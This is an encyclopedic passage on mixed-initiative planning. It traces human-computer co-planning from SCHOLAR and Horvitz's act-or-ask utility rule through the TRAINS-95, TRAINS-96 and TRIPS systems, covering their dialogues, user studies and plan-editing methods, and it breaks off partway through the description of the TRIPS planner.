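# Mixed-initiative planning: how people and machines have built plans together, from TRAINS and TRIPS to Mars rovers and language-model agents

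## What mixed-initiative planning is and why it arose

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program build one plan together, and either can take the initiative, which means directing what the pair does next, for example by proposing a goal, asking a question or changing the plan. The person might set a goal, the program might return a draft plan with a warning, and the person might then remove one step and ask for another. Researchers have built such systems for railway routing, military operations and the daily work of Mars rovers, and the approach has returned in agents built on large language models.

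### Classical planning and what it takes for granted

An automated planner is a program that searches for actions leading from a described starting situation to stated goals. It works from a domain model, which formally describes the possible actions, their conditions and effects, and the rules a plan must obey. In an invented delivery problem, a van and a parcel are at a depot, the goal is to have the parcel at a shop, and the domain model contains three actions.

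| Action | What must hold before | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Van and parcel at the depot | Parcel is in the van |
| Drive | Van at the depot | Van is at the shop |
| Unload | Van at the shop, parcel in the van | Parcel is at the shop |

The planner looks for actions whose conditions already hold, which at the start are loading and driving. Driving first puts an empty van at the shop, where no action in the model can move the parcel, so the planner abandons that branch. Loading first lets the van drive to the shop with the parcel and unload it there. The planner returns the sequence load, drive, unload, then stops.

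*Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support*, a conference tutorial (Kambhampati and Talamadupula, 2015), lists the assumptions behind this procedure. The starting state is completely known, the action descriptions are complete, the goals are fully specified and not open to negotiation, and one request produces one plan. Under those conditions planning is pure inference, because the problem statement determines which plans are correct and the computer only has to find one.

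A dispatcher reading the draft plan on the screen knows that the shop's loading bay closes at noon. Nobody entered that fact, so the description of the world was incomplete. The closing time is a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy. She would also like to keep the van out of the market square, but would accept the square if the detour added an hour. That is a preference, a condition that makes a plan better when met but does not rule it out when missed. While reading the draft, she also remembers a second parcel for the same street, so the goal has changed too, and she needs a revision of the plan she has just read.

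Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) argue in *TRAINS-95*, the report on a system that planned train routes in conversation with its user, that it is impossible in practice to put all of this into the model beforehand. Which facts matter becomes clear only as the plan develops, the whole situation may be too large to represent, and a manager's preferences shift during the work and often stay unspoken. Arthur Kirkpatrick, Bistra Dilkina and William Havens make a related point in Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005), *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, that a condition may be so specialised that the modellers forget it until they see a "solution" that violates it. If they are right, showing someone a concrete plan is one way to find missing constraints, and better preparation will reduce the need for review but not remove it.

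Ferguson, Allen and Miller informally analyzed one hour of conversation between people solving problems together and found that only 23% of the utterances explicitly added or refined actions. In much of the rest, people compared options or worked out what the situation was. The sample is small, but it suggests that a program that only searches for action sequences would do less than half of the work.

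The assumptions need not all fail at once. Kambhampati and Talamadupula class MAPGEN, the planner for NASA's Mars rovers, as having a complete model of what actions do but an incomplete model of what its users prefer.

### From a tutoring program to military planning

The term "mixed-initiative" is older than its use in planning. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace its first known use to Jaime Carbonell, who applied it in 1970 to his teaching program, SCHOLAR. Earlier teaching programs followed a script, but SCHOLAR stored facts about geography in a network and generated its questions from them. It could also answer the student's questions from the same network, so either side could steer the lesson.

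Significant interest in doing the same with plans came in the 1990s. Kambhampati and Talamadupula credit NASA and the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, a programme of the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency and an Air Force laboratory. Much of the Initiative's work concerned logistics and evacuations. It helped pay for TRAINS-95 and supported O-Plan. In *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2* (1994), Tate described the person and the program as constraining a shared set of partial plans.

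In 1996, Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott collected the open problems in a chapter on developing human-computer mixed-initiative planning. Kambhampati and Talamadupula cite the chapter as a sign that the field recognised several of its critical challenges early. Nearly twenty years after it appeared, they still listed many challenges. A planner that works with people has to interpret what those people are doing, revise its plan repeatedly while keeping the interaction coherent, cope with incomplete preferences and models, explain its failures, and decide when asking for help is worthwhile.

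Some of the early enthusiasm arose because planners of the period were very slow. Kambhampati and Talamadupula say that researchers partly wanted people as a "crutch", since the user had to learn how the planner searched and help it along. Interest in involving people revived even after later work made plan generation much faster, because a faster planner still lacks the dispatcher's knowledge of the loading bay.

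Responsibility was another motive for mixed-initiative planning, and faster search does not remove it either. *A Hybrid Architecture for Real-Time Mixed-Initiative Planning and Control*, from 1997, starts from critical applications in which society insists on human control even though the work strains human ability. Its examples are the incidents involving the American warships USS Stark and USS Vincennes in the Persian Gulf. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens later turned this point into design requirements. Under these, a person should be able to scrutinise a high-stakes plan and must approve it before anyone carries it out. If the operator is accountable to others for the choice, the system should help to explain it.

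These were good reasons to build mixed-initiative planners, but progress was slow. The preface to the 2005 workshop said that few successful systems had reached real use.

### What counts as mixed initiative

The two definitions that later writers quote most come from James Allen of the University of Rochester and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. Both contributed to *Mixed-initiative interaction* (Allen, Guinn and Horvitz, 1999), a set of three short essays. Marti Hearst's introduction to the essays related the subject to a public debate of the time between people who wanted software agents to automate users' tasks and people who wanted better tools that kept the user in control. Mixed initiative seemed to offer a way to avoid choosing between the two approaches.

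Allen, as quoted by Jiang and Arkin, defines mixed-initiative interaction as a flexible strategy in which "each agent can contribute to the task that it can do best". In the most general case, the agents negotiate their roles as they work instead of fixing them in advance. Horvitz's definition covers methods that let people and automated services interleave their contributions, efficiently and naturally, as they work towards a solution.

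Both definitions call for interleaved contributions, but they describe different relationships between the parties. Allen describes agents that can discuss how to divide the work, and either might coordinate the other. Horvitz describes users and services, so one party has the problem and the other helps with it. A delivery planner that could propose "I will route the vans while you call the customers" would fit Allen's most general case. A planner that only offers well-timed drafts would fit Horvitz's definition, but only the weaker form of Allen's.

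Neither definition specifies what initiative is, as Jiang and Arkin complain. They found several senses in earlier work by Robin Cohen and colleagues, including control over the flow of a conversation and the power to carry out a task towards solving the problem. Their own definition, written for robots, is stricter than Allen's or Horvitz's: initiative is mixed only when each member of the team may intervene and seize control from the other. A planner that always waits for its user's approval would fail this test, which seems too strict for plans that someone must answer for. Ferguson, Allen and Miller require only that person and system be on "roughly equal ground" in the dialogue, and add that the two are not equals because they are good at different things.

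Allen also distinguished levels of initiative, which Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002), in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, illustrate mainly with telephone orders for pizza. At a basic level, called unsolicited reporting, one party volunteers information out of turn. For example, the system asks what size of pizza the caller wants, the caller says "sausage", and the system records the topping and asks about the size again. At another level, a party opens a subdialogue, for instance to clear up an answer it did not understand, and leads the conversation until the matter is settled. At the most sophisticated level, called negotiated initiative, the parties discuss who should lead. The paper's example is a married couple who both have news and have to decide who tells theirs first.

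The levels also apply to the van example. The dispatcher reports unasked that a bridge is closed, the program asks which of two bridges she means, and the two decide together whether she or the program will replan the afternoon. In practice the levels are hard to separate, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that even who holds the initiative at a given moment can be contentious. They also cite a useful exclusion from David Novick and Stephen Sutton, that taking turns in a fixed order is not enough because contributions must be able to come unanticipated.

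### When a program should act unasked

If a program may take the initiative, it needs some way of deciding when to do so. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, also from 1999, answered with decision theory. The program estimates the probability p that the user has a certain goal, given the evidence so far. It then compares the expected utility of acting with that of not acting, where utility is a number from 0 to 1 for how good an outcome is for the user:

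Expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal present) + (1 − p) × u(act, goal absent)

Expected utility of waiting = p × u(wait, goal present) + (1 − p) × u(wait, goal absent)

The program acts if the first number is larger. Suppose the dispatcher opens a message about a delayed parcel, and the planner could draw up a new route before she asks for one. The following utilities are invented.

| | She wants a new route | She does not |
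|---|---|---|
| Planner acts | 1 | 0 |
| Planner waits | 0.4 | 1 |

If she wants a route and the planner waits, the outcome is still worth 0.4, because she can request one herself with some delay. The expected utility of acting is then p, and that of waiting is 0.4p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.6p. The two are equal when 1.6p = 1, which gives a threshold of p = 0.625. The threshold is above one half because an unwanted route is worse for her than a late one. At even odds the planner should wait, because acting would be worth 0.5 and waiting 0.7.

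The threshold depends on the situation. Horvitz gives the example of a larger screen, where an unwanted window covers less of what the user is doing. If that raised the utility of acting wrongly from 0 to 0.4, the threshold in the delivery case would fall to 0.5. The threshold rises when the user is deep in other work, because interruptions then do more harm.

The program can also ask the user, which is less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than taking the right action immediately. If asking had a utility of 0.8 whether or not the dispatcher wanted a route, there would be two thresholds instead of one. The planner should wait when p is below one third, ask when p is between one third and 0.8, and act when p is above 0.8.

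Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar program. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated whether the user would want to schedule something after reading an email. LookOut then waited, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment, which the user could correct before saving. When it could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week, because Horvitz preferred that it do less but do it correctly. Users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. Horvitz also timed several users and found that they spent more time on longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. He supports the rule with reasoning and a working example, but reports no comparison of people's scheduling with and without it.

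The rule is still used to frame the problem, and a spring 2026 university lecture by Mutlu presents it as the foundational framework for proactive systems. It is harder to apply to a whole plan than to a calendar entry. LookOut had to infer one kind of goal and offered one kind of service, while a change to one delivery in a plan can disrupt several others. The rule also requires utilities, which depend on users' preferences, and Ferguson, Allen and Miller say a planner usually cannot obtain those preferences in advance.

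### Three questions about any shared plan

Language-model agents have revived the problem of when to act and when to ask. In these programs, a large language model, trained on large amounts of text, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools over many steps. The agent's plan is often a list of steps in ordinary language. Writing or revising that list together with a user is now called co-planning.

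Finer schemes exist for comparing systems as different as a rover planner and a language-model agent. *Seven Aspects of Mixed-Initiative Reasoning* (Tecuci, Boicu and Cox, 2007), for example, uses task, control, awareness, communication, personalisation, architecture and evaluation. For a plan that two parties share, three questions cover most of what matters to the user.

The first question is who may start a change. In some systems only the user can reopen a finished step, while in others the program may propose a revision or make one unasked. The second is what the user sees, which may be only the list of steps or may also include the reasons for them and the consequences of changing one. The last is what the planner does with a user's edit. If the dispatcher moves the van's departure to ten o'clock, the planner may treat the new time as a hard constraint or a preference, refuse it with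 an explanation, or overwrite it without notice the next time it searches.

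## TRAINS-95: planning train routes by conversation

Researchers on the TRAINS project at the University of Rochester recorded people planning together before they had a program that outsiders could talk to. They later drew on the recordings for the vocabulary and grammar of TRAINS-95, which helped users route trains and accepted speech, typing and mouse clicks.

### The conversations behind the program

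In each recording, one speaker had a freight problem to solve and the other acted as a planning assistant. One problem, described in the University of Rochester's *Details on Annotated TRAINS dialogs*, included shipping a tanker of orange juice to a town called Avon. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) distributes the recordings as the *TRAINS Dialog Corpus*, which holds 98 dialogues on 20 tasks, with 34 speakers, about 5,900 turns and six and a half hours of speech. The researchers kept the setting as close as they could to talking with a computer, but nobody pretended to be one. The conversations show what an ideal assistant might do and what a program would have to handle.

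According to the University of Rochester's *TRAINS spoken dialogue transcriptions*, the assistant's map had details that the user's map lacked. The problems varied enough that the listed dialogues lasted anywhere from 42 seconds to just over 13 minutes.

The table gives the full breakdown of the hour of such talk that Ferguson and colleagues analysed, with invented examples.

| What the utterance did | Share | Example |
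|---|---|---|
| Evaluated or compared options | 25% | "Going through Bath is two hours shorter" |
| Suggested actions | 23% | "Send the engine to Avon" |
| Established the state of the world | 13% | "Is there a tanker at Corning?" |
| Clarified or confirmed what someone said | 13% | "Did you say Avon?" |
| Discussed how to solve the problem | 10% | "Let's do the oranges first" |
| Summarised actions | 10% | "So it goes to Bath, then Avon" |
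| Identified problems or alternatives | 7% | "That track will be busy by then" |

People spent slightly more of their talk judging options than proposing actions, even though the two partners were about equally able. Ferguson and colleagues expected the share of evaluation to grow when one partner is a computer, because a computer can do more and larger analyses. They also expected more talk about the state of the world in a realistic setting. That is plausible, but such talk probably made up 13% of their sample partly because the user's map lacked details that the user could get only by asking.

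TRAINS-95 had a much easier job than the human assistants, because it only moved trains between cities and didn't have to handle oranges or tankers. *Towards Intelligent Collaborative Assistants*, a retrospective set of slides by Ferguson, Allen and colleagues, describes the step from people to program as a deliberate simplification, with simpler language and a less perceptive problem solver. The earlier TRAINS prototypes had relied mostly on written language and made little attempt to understand anything but full sentences.

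### From a spoken request to a line on the map

TRAINS-95 showed the user a map of cities and rail lines, mostly in the northeastern United States, with engines at some of the cities. The task was to get engines to a set of destinations. Bad weather, track repairs or heavy traffic could delay trains at certain places, and the user might learn of these delays only when a route ran through one of those places.

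In one session, a user asked to take a train from Detroit to Washington. The speech recogniser, Sphinx-II from Carnegie Mellon University, garbled the start of the sentence into "let's see contain" but got both cities right. Errors like this were common because Ferguson and colleagues had deliberately used an off-the-shelf recogniser trained on airline reservations. Its vocabulary of about 3,000 words included some that were unlikely to be useful for planning train routes, such as "Riyadh" and "movie". A correction program trained on the recogniser's errors in earlier sessions changed "see" to "send", which brought the sentence closer to what the user had said but didn't fully correct it.

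The text then went to the parser, which had a lexicon of 1,700 words and 275 grammar rules. It produced a list of speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as requesting, confirming or rejecting. When it could not parse the words as a whole sentence, it pieced together the fragments it could interpret. Here it found an "okay", a stretch it could not interpret, and a phrase naming a route from Detroit to Washington. The parser also treated typed text and mouse clicks as contributions to the conversation.

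The next modules worked out what the user was trying to do. One matched names and words such as "it" to objects on the map. Another, the verbal reasoner, applied a ranked list of rules to the speech acts and a record of the conversation so far. The program had not yet proposed anything, so "okay" had nothing to confirm. The verbal reasoner ignored the unintelligible part and took the remaining phrase as a new goal, which made sense because an engine was in Detroit.

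The problem solver handled requests to extend or change the plan, consulting a domain reasoner that held the map and found routes. In this case Washington was too far for the route finder, so the program asked the user which way to go. If it had found a route, it would have drawn it on the map and, if there was trouble along it, flashed the place red and spoken a warning.

The program could therefore understand a request that it could not carry out. In the next version, described in *The Design and Implementation of the TRAINS-96 System* (Ferguson, Allen and colleagues, 1996), the problem solver gave every request one score for whether it was reasonable at that point in the plan and another for whether the program could satisfy it. With a single score, a sensible request that was too hard would look the same as a misunderstanding.

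When the user asked for a route to pass through a particular city, the domain reasoner first determined where the new demand fitted into the plan. It then added the demand as a hard constraint, if necessary dropping softer conditions such as its own preference for avoiding congested cities. Finally, it searched for a new route, favouring the one that changed the current plan least, a policy called minimal perturbation.

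### Look, then leap

Ferguson and colleagues derived a cycle of four steps from the recorded conversations and built a simple version of it into the program. The partners first focus on one goal, such as getting a train to Syracuse. They gather constraints on the solution, such as which engine to use and what the user prefers. As soon as the program can produce a solution efficiently, it instantiates one, committing to a complete, specific route. Either partner can then criticise the route. They return to gathering constraints if one of them suggests a change, and move on to another goal if the route is acceptable.

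Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that planners had been alternating between expanding a plan and criticising it since the 1970s. TRAINS-95 was unusual in choosing a specific solution so early. Many planners of the time followed a least-commitment strategy, postponing each decision until something forced it. Such a planner might record that some engine must reach Syracuse from the south without choosing the engine or the line. This is sensible for a program working alone, because any early choice may turn out to be wrong and take time to undo.

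A person looking at that half-finished plan, however, has little to react to, because nobody can notice that a route runs through a snowstorm until it is drawn on the map. Ferguson and colleagues call the early, concrete route a "straw plan" and compare it to the "straw man" that committees often start with when they draft a policy. Its purpose is to give the other party something to criticise. They named their strategy "look then leap", in contrast to the "wait and see" of least commitment. They argue that when two parties must agree on a plan, it seems more efficient to propose a solution and correct it than to stay abstract for as long as possible.

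The argument depends on corrections being easy to make and on users actually making them. In the Detroit session, the user rejected the first route to Washington and asked to go through Cincinnati instead. The recogniser transcribed "no" as "now" and missed the city's name. The program still treated the utterance as a correction and drew a route around two cities with delays, on the assumption that the user wanted to avoid them. The user accepted it and never mentioned Cincinnati again. The new route was reasonable and the conversation kept moving, but the user had asked for something specific and settled for what was on the screen, which is a risk with any straw plan.

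Another difficulty, which Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge, is the size of the plan. A straw plan for one train is a coloured line that anyone can understand at a glance. They thought the strategy would need to be generalised for larger and more detailed plans, because an enormous graph would not help anyone criticise the plan.

### Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal

Ferguson and colleagues published a full dialogue that shows this cycle. The user first says that trains must get to Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal, and the program highlights the three cities. The user then asks to start by sending the trains from Chicago to Detroit. The program draws a route through Toledo and immediately warns that bad weather at the Toledo terminal will add five hours.

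The program proposed a route and warned about the five-hour delay in the same turn. Ferguson and colleagues explain that nobody had given it criteria for judging routes, so it could not determine whether the delay mattered. The warning left that decision to the user, who replied that the delay was fine and went on to the next goal, a train from Atlanta to Syracuse.

Here the program had too few constraints to produce a straw plan, so it asked for a route. The user told it to go through Charleston and Pittsburgh. This left part of the route open, and the program drew a line through Cincinnati and warned that construction there was delaying traffic. The user kept Charleston but replaced Pittsburgh with Buffalo, without asking the program to avoid Cincinnati. The program drew a new route with no warning, and the user said it was great. The user also asked for a route from Philadelphia to Montreal,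 accepted the program's first attempt, and declared the job done.

Both the user and the program took the initiative. The user set all the goals, chose their order and made the final decision on every route. The program gave two unprompted warnings and started one short subdialogue to get information it needed. It never suggested a different destination or changed a finished route on its own, and it did not offer a way around Cincinnati. The exchange would fail Jiang and Arkin's test of mixed initiative because the program could not seize control from the user.

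The map showed the user what the program proposed and where it predicted trouble. It did not show why the program had chosen one route over another, and often there was no reason. Ferguson and colleagues had limited the route finder to segments of fewer than four hops (stretches of track between neighbouring cities), and it chose at random among the paths within that limit.

### Sixteen students and eighty sessions

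To find out whether people without training could use the program, Ferguson and colleagues recruited 16 undergraduates from computer science courses. None had used TRAINS-95 before, and only five had used a speech recogniser. After a two-minute training video, each student attempted five routing problems, for a total of 80 sessions. Every problem involved moving three trains to three cities while three places on the map had delays, and one of the routes always needed more than four hops. The students alternated between speech and keyboard for the first four problems. They could choose either for the fifth, and 12 of the 16 chose speech.

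They reached the stated goals in 73 of the 80 sessions. On average, they took only 68% as long with speech as with the keyboard, although the recogniser got only about 75% of the words right. The plans were of similar quality, measured by how long the trains would take to travel the routes. Ferguson and colleagues suspected this was a record for newcomers to an AI planning system, but added that the task was very simple.

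Speech was faster but less reliable. All seven failures came from the 44 spoken sessions, so roughly one spoken session in six failed. In three of them, the student misread what the program had done, believed that the trains had arrived, and stopped too early. In the other four, the program proposed an inefficient route, the student rejected it, and recognition errors turned the rejection into an acceptance. The program then took the student's further corrections as requests to extend the route, so the route continued past its destination.

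The students also seemed to get quicker with practice. In *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, Stent and Allen (1997) report that average times fell from 371 seconds on the first problem to 174 on the fourth, then rose to 274 on the fifth. They interpret this as a slight learning curve, but all the students worked through the problems in the same order, so the times may equally reflect how hard each problem was.

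The experiment compared only two ways of talking to the same program, and showed that the program could use the context of a conversation to make up for a poor speech recogniser. No student or program planned alone, so the experiment cannot show that the pair did better than either would have done separately. A student with a pencil and the same map might have finished sooner. The experiment also did not compare "look then leap" with a more cautious strategy. Unlike earlier work, which examined how well planners search, it measured what people could get done with a planner. Allen, Schubert and Ferguson (1997), in *Planning in Complex Worlds via Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, call it the first usability-based evaluation of a planning system but also "a preliminary first step", which seems fair.

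### Would a perfect route planner have ended the conversation?

Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that for such a simple railway they could easily have built a perfect reasoner, one that solved each problem as soon as the user stated the goals. They weakened the route finder to force people to interact with it. But they claim that even with a perfect route planner they would still have needed all the system's other components.

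Taken literally, the claim is hard to dispute. Someone has to tell even a perfect route planner where the trains should go, and the planner has to show the result. If users are to speak freely, the system still needs the recogniser, the parser and the record of the conversation. The more important question for mixed-initiative planning is whether a perfect planner would leave the user and the system anything to discuss after the first plan was on the screen.

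For the problems in the experiment, the answer is probably very little. The users had no goal except to get the trains to their destinations quickly, and the program knew the map and the delays. Four of the 15 turns in the published dialogue arose from the limits of the route finder: the question about Atlanta, the user's answer, the line through Cincinnati and the correction. A perfect route finder could have drawn all three routes in reply to the user's opening sentence. It would also have avoided the inefficient proposals that led to four of the seven failures when students rejected them.

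The exchange about Toledo is harder to interpret, because the user accepted a five-hour delay without giving a reason. Ferguson and colleagues treat this as an example of a preference that the user need not make explicit, but it is unclear from the dialogue whether the user had a reason to favor the Toledo line or simply did not care. If the user did not care, a planner that avoided Toledo would have done just as well. If the user had an unstated reason, even a perfect planner would have had to propose a route and wait for an objection, because its model did not contain that reason.

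So the broader claim rests on the recorded human conversations and on the argument that nobody can put every goal and fact into the model beforehand. That argument is convincing for realistic work, but TRAINS-95 did not test it. A proper test would give the same users both a weak and a perfect route finder, and problems in which they cared about something missing from the model.

The follow-up study offers some indirect evidence that better routes would not have been enough. TRAINS-96 added realistic distances and travel times and was supposed to make routes easier to modify. Stent and Allen tested it with 16 new participants and counted 64 dialogues, leaving out each person's first as practice. Participants did not meet their goals in 17 of these, not counting dialogues in which the system crashed. In seven of the 17, they had met every goal but then lost the solution while trying to change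 a route. One participant had a complete plan after two minutes and spent almost seven more trying to change one line of it.

Participants also rated the causes of their difficulties on a scale from 1 to 10. Language understanding averaged 5.38 and speech recognition 5.04, compared with 3.49 for route planning. These ratings are only a rough guide, because users could not see which module had failed. Stent and Allen also found no statistically significant effect of the two features they set out to test. They explain more clearly what went wrong when people tried to edit a route. A participant would phrase the same request in five or six ways, and the program failed to carry it out each time. Some participants spoke unnaturally or returned to an earlier route without signalling the change of subject. More often, the problem was in the discourse manager, which interpreted the user's words,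 or in the planner, which had a bug that the team later fixed.

Even a perfect route finder could not have determined which of three routes a user wanted to reopen. Several participants asked for a way to cancel a route they had set earlier, and one suggested that the program offer to lock a finished route until the user explicitly unlocked it.

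## TRIPS: working out which part of a plan the user wants to change

The Rochester group's next system, TRIPS (The Rochester Interactive Planning System), helped a manager evacuate an island by truck and helicopter. Its plans had many more parts than the previous system's, so it was harder to tell which part a user wanted to change. Users could again speak, type or use the mouse.

### Evacuating Pacifica

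A hurricane is approaching the fictional island of Pacifica, and the manager must get the inhabitants to one city, from which they can presumably reach safety. The weather or limits on time or cost may rule out some plans. Ferguson and Allen write in *The Pacifica Domain* (2000) that the task suited their research because it has a clear end, the quality of a plan is easy to measure, and they could raise the difficulty from trivial to more than TRIPS could solve on its own.

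In one session with the 1997 version, which the University of Rochester transcribed, seven groups of people were waiting in four cities, and two trucks and a helicopter stood at the city of Delta. The user sent a truck to bring the people from Calypso to Delta and learned the trip would take 6 hours and 54 minutes. The user then asked about going along the coast, which would have taken almost two hours longer, and said "forget it". TRIPS dropped the coastal route and kept the original one. Next the user assigned the other truck to the people at Exodus, then gave that trip to the helicopter and sent the truck to Barnacle and Abyss.

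Then the user reported that the Delta bridge was out. TRIPS highlighted the actions that might need revision but left the changes to the user, who sent one truck along the coast, stopped the other at South Delta, and told the helicopter to collect the people there. TRIPS answered "Alright", but when the user asked where everyone was, one group was still at South Delta. The user asked for the helicopter again, and TRIPS replied that there were no people at South Delta. It accepted the request when the user referred to the people "at" South Delta rather than "from" it. The earlier wording may have failed because nobody had started out there. In a final simulation, the plan succeeded in 94% of 250 runs.

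In six of the session's seven failed exchanges, the speech recogniser had misheard, added or missed a word, and three of those six were simple questions, such as where the people were. Much of the session was nevertheless spent changing an existing plan. *TRIPS* (Ferguson and Allen, 1999), a short paper that accompanied a conference demonstration, reports that planning from scratch had turned out not to be the most important part of the system, because users have to keep refining their plans.

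### One plan at four levels

A plan in TRAINS-95 was little more than a set of routes. TRIPS represented each plan at four levels, which *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* (Allen and Ferguson, 2002) describes in detail.

The top level contains the objectives, which are goals that the program can divide into smaller goals. For example, evacuating Abyss is part of the objective of evacuating the island. The second level is the task structure, an abstract plan that records the actions, what each one depends on and the constraints on their order. It leaves exact times open, so many schedules can fit it. The third level is the straw plan, which serves the same purpose as in TRAINS-95. It settles every remaining choice and gives each action a start and end time. The fourth level is the expected scenario, which describes the state of the world before, during and after the plan, including relevant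 outside events.

Suppose truck one is due to bring the people at Abyss to Delta, and the user says "let's use a helicopter instead". Suppose also that the helicopter holds half as many people as the truck. The times below are invented and exclude loading.

| Level | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Get the people at Abyss to Delta | Get the people at Abyss to Delta by helicopter |
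| Task structure | Truck one drives to Abyss, loads, drives to Delta, unloads | The helicopter flies to Abyss, loads, flies to Delta, unloads, then does it all again |
| Straw plan | Leave Delta at 8:00, return at 14:00 | Leave at 8:00, return at 10:00, leave again, return at 12:00 |
| Expected scenario | Everyone is at Abyss until 11:00 and at Delta from 14:00 | Half are at Delta from 10:00 and the rest from 12:00 |

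If TRIPS had simply replaced "truck" with "helicopter" in the old task structure, the plan would have left half the people at Abyss. Allen and Ferguson say that when two vehicles need different kinds of plan, for instance because their capacities differ, directly changing the solution produces an incoherent plan. TRIPS has to change the objective and replan that part. It adds the helicopter as a constraint, breaks the objective into new tasks, schedules them and works out the consequences.

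The user saw the result mainly through the straw plan, which supplied many of the maps and charts. The screen showed the routes on a map, a timeline of the plan, the people still waiting in each city and the availability of each vehicle. When the user commented on part of the straw plan, such as a route, the program usually changed the reason for that part, at one of the two levels above, and then produced a new straw plan.

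Questions about the plan can also involve several levels. The program uses the straw plan or the expected scenario to answer "how long will it take?" Whether the answer is good enough depends on the objectives, which include conditions such as "as soon as possible" or "by ten o'clock".

Allen and Ferguson claim that all four levels are necessary. Their examples make a good case for separating goals from schedules, but they report no comparison with a simpler representation.

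### A question with six readings

The problem-solving manager, which connected the language software to the planner, interpreted the user's edits. It had to determine what the user wanted to do and which part of the plan was involved. Often it could not determine either one first, because whether a request counts as a modification depends on what the plan already contains, and which part to look at depends on whether the request is a modification.

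Allen and Ferguson's example is "Can we use a helicopter to get the people from Abyss". The user may be asking whether this is possible or suggesting it. Either way, the helicopter could have three different roles in the plan.

| Plan so far | What the helicopter would do | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for the people at Abyss | Evacuate them | Add a goal |
| A truck takes people from Calypso as far as Abyss, on their way to Delta | Carry them on to Delta | Extend a solution |
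| A truck takes the people at Abyss to Delta | Replace the truck | Modify a solution |

The manager used certain words as cues. "Instead" signals a modification, and "I want to" most likely introduces a new goal. The manager also checked whether each interpretation was plausible, since a user cannot introduce a goal that the plan already includes or delete an action that it doesn't contain. When no cue word suggested otherwise, the manager first tried extending the current solution, then modifying it, and considered a new goal only if neither fit.

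In the third row of the table, the question about the helicopter has no cue word, so the manager tries an extension first. The truck already takes these people all the way to Delta, so the solution has no gap to fill. The manager then tries a modification, finds the truck's journey from Abyss and interprets the question as being about replacing the truck. A new goal would have failed the plausibility test, because the plan already includes evacuating Abyss.

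Even when the plan stays the same, the meaning of the user's question can depend on which city it names. If the user asks about the people at Barnacle, for whom there is no plan yet, the user probably wants to add a new goal. If the user asks about getting the people from Delta, the user probably wants to extend the plan so that a helicopter picks up the evacuees after the truck has delivered them. Grammar alone can't distinguish the two requests, because the sentences differ only in the city.

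Statements of fact can be just as ambiguous. *An Architecture For More Realistic Conversational Systems* (Allen, Ferguson and Stent, 2001) gives the example of a user who says that a bridge is blocked. If the current plan uses the bridge, this probably means that the plan needs to change. If reopening the bridge would be a reasonable goal in its own right, the user may be proposing that. The program can use its task-specific components to check whether each condition holds.

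The order of preference fits what Allen and Ferguson saw in practice, since specifying and extending solutions were the most common operations. Wrongly guessing that the user wants an extension is probably also the least harmful mistake, because an extension adds to the plan without removing anything the user has accepted. But Allen and Ferguson describe the ordering as a simple strategy and wanted to replace it with a more detailed model of how people solve problems.

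The manager also assumed that the user was still discussing the same plan and objective unless something indicated otherwise, such as "let's go back to the helicopter plan". Allen and Ferguson reported that this worked reasonably well. It would have worked less well for the TRAINS-96 participants who returned to an earlier route without signalling the change.

### Changing a goal or changing the way to reach it

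Once the manager had decided that a request was a modification, it turned the request into three lists. For "Send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath", they are as follows:

- Necessary condition: the solution contains an action with truck one and the destination Bath.
- Delete: the destination Bath.
- Add: the destination Abyss.

The manager searched for a part of the plan that met the necessary condition, starting with whatever the user had last discussed. If truck one never went to Bath, the request had nothing to apply to. This check kept the program from making a change the user could not have meant.

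It then had to work out whether the user wanted a different goal or a different way to reach the same goal. To decide, it checked whether the item to delete, the destination Bath, appeared in the objective at the top level of the current plan.

Suppose the objective is to bring the people at Exodus to Bath. Bath appears in the objective, so the manager changes the objective to Abyss and calls the planner for a new solution. Now suppose the objective is to bring the same people to Delta, with truck one taking them as far as Bath and a helicopter collecting them there. Bath now appears only in the solution, so the manager has the planner delete the truck's journey to Bath, insert one to Abyss and repair the rest of the plan. The helicopter then has to collect its passengers at Abyss, although the user never mentioned the helicopter.

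The test works only if the program has identified the user's goal. Users sometimes suggested an action without giving the reason, such as sending a truck somewhere before saying whom it should collect. Allen and Ferguson say that failing to identify these unstated goals was one of the major causes of failure in the system and stopped users from modifying some plans as they wished. A person hearing the same request would probably guess the goal or ask about it.

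Removing something from a plan raises a similar problem, because the user may or may not still want to achieve the goal it served. TRIPS distinguished three operations.

| Operation | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | "Scratch that" | Returns to an earlier point in the history of the work |
| Modify | "Don't send the truck to Abyss" | Removes the journey but keeps the goal of evacuating Abyss |
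| Cancel | "Forget about the people at Abyss" | Removes both the journey and the goal |

The program should look for transport for the people at Abyss after the second command, because they still need it, but not after the third. An undo instead restores the previous plan, including any route that the last edit replaced. Allen and Ferguson concede that these categories overlap in practice, because most commands that could be an undo could also be some kind of modification. In the 1997 session, "Forget it" was a fourth case, rejecting the coastal option and leaving the truck's original journey in place.

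### A planner that could miss solutions

To act on these operations, TRIPS needed a planner that could do more than take a goal and return a plan. The group started with one that Allen and a colleague had described in 1983, which represents actions and facts as intervals of time. This planner picks a goal that the plan doesn't yet support. It then either assumes that an existing fact will persist, for example that a parked truck stays where it is, or adds an action that achieves the goal. It resolves any conflict this creates and moves on to the next unsupported goal.

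The method can handle overlapping actions and outside events, but it was too slow for realistic problems. Allen and Ferguson therefore made a hybrid by dividing the work among several components:

- The task decomposer chooses the actions. It works like a hierarchical task network, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones by stored recipes. The recipe for evacuating a city is to get vehicles there, load the people, send them to their destination and unload them.
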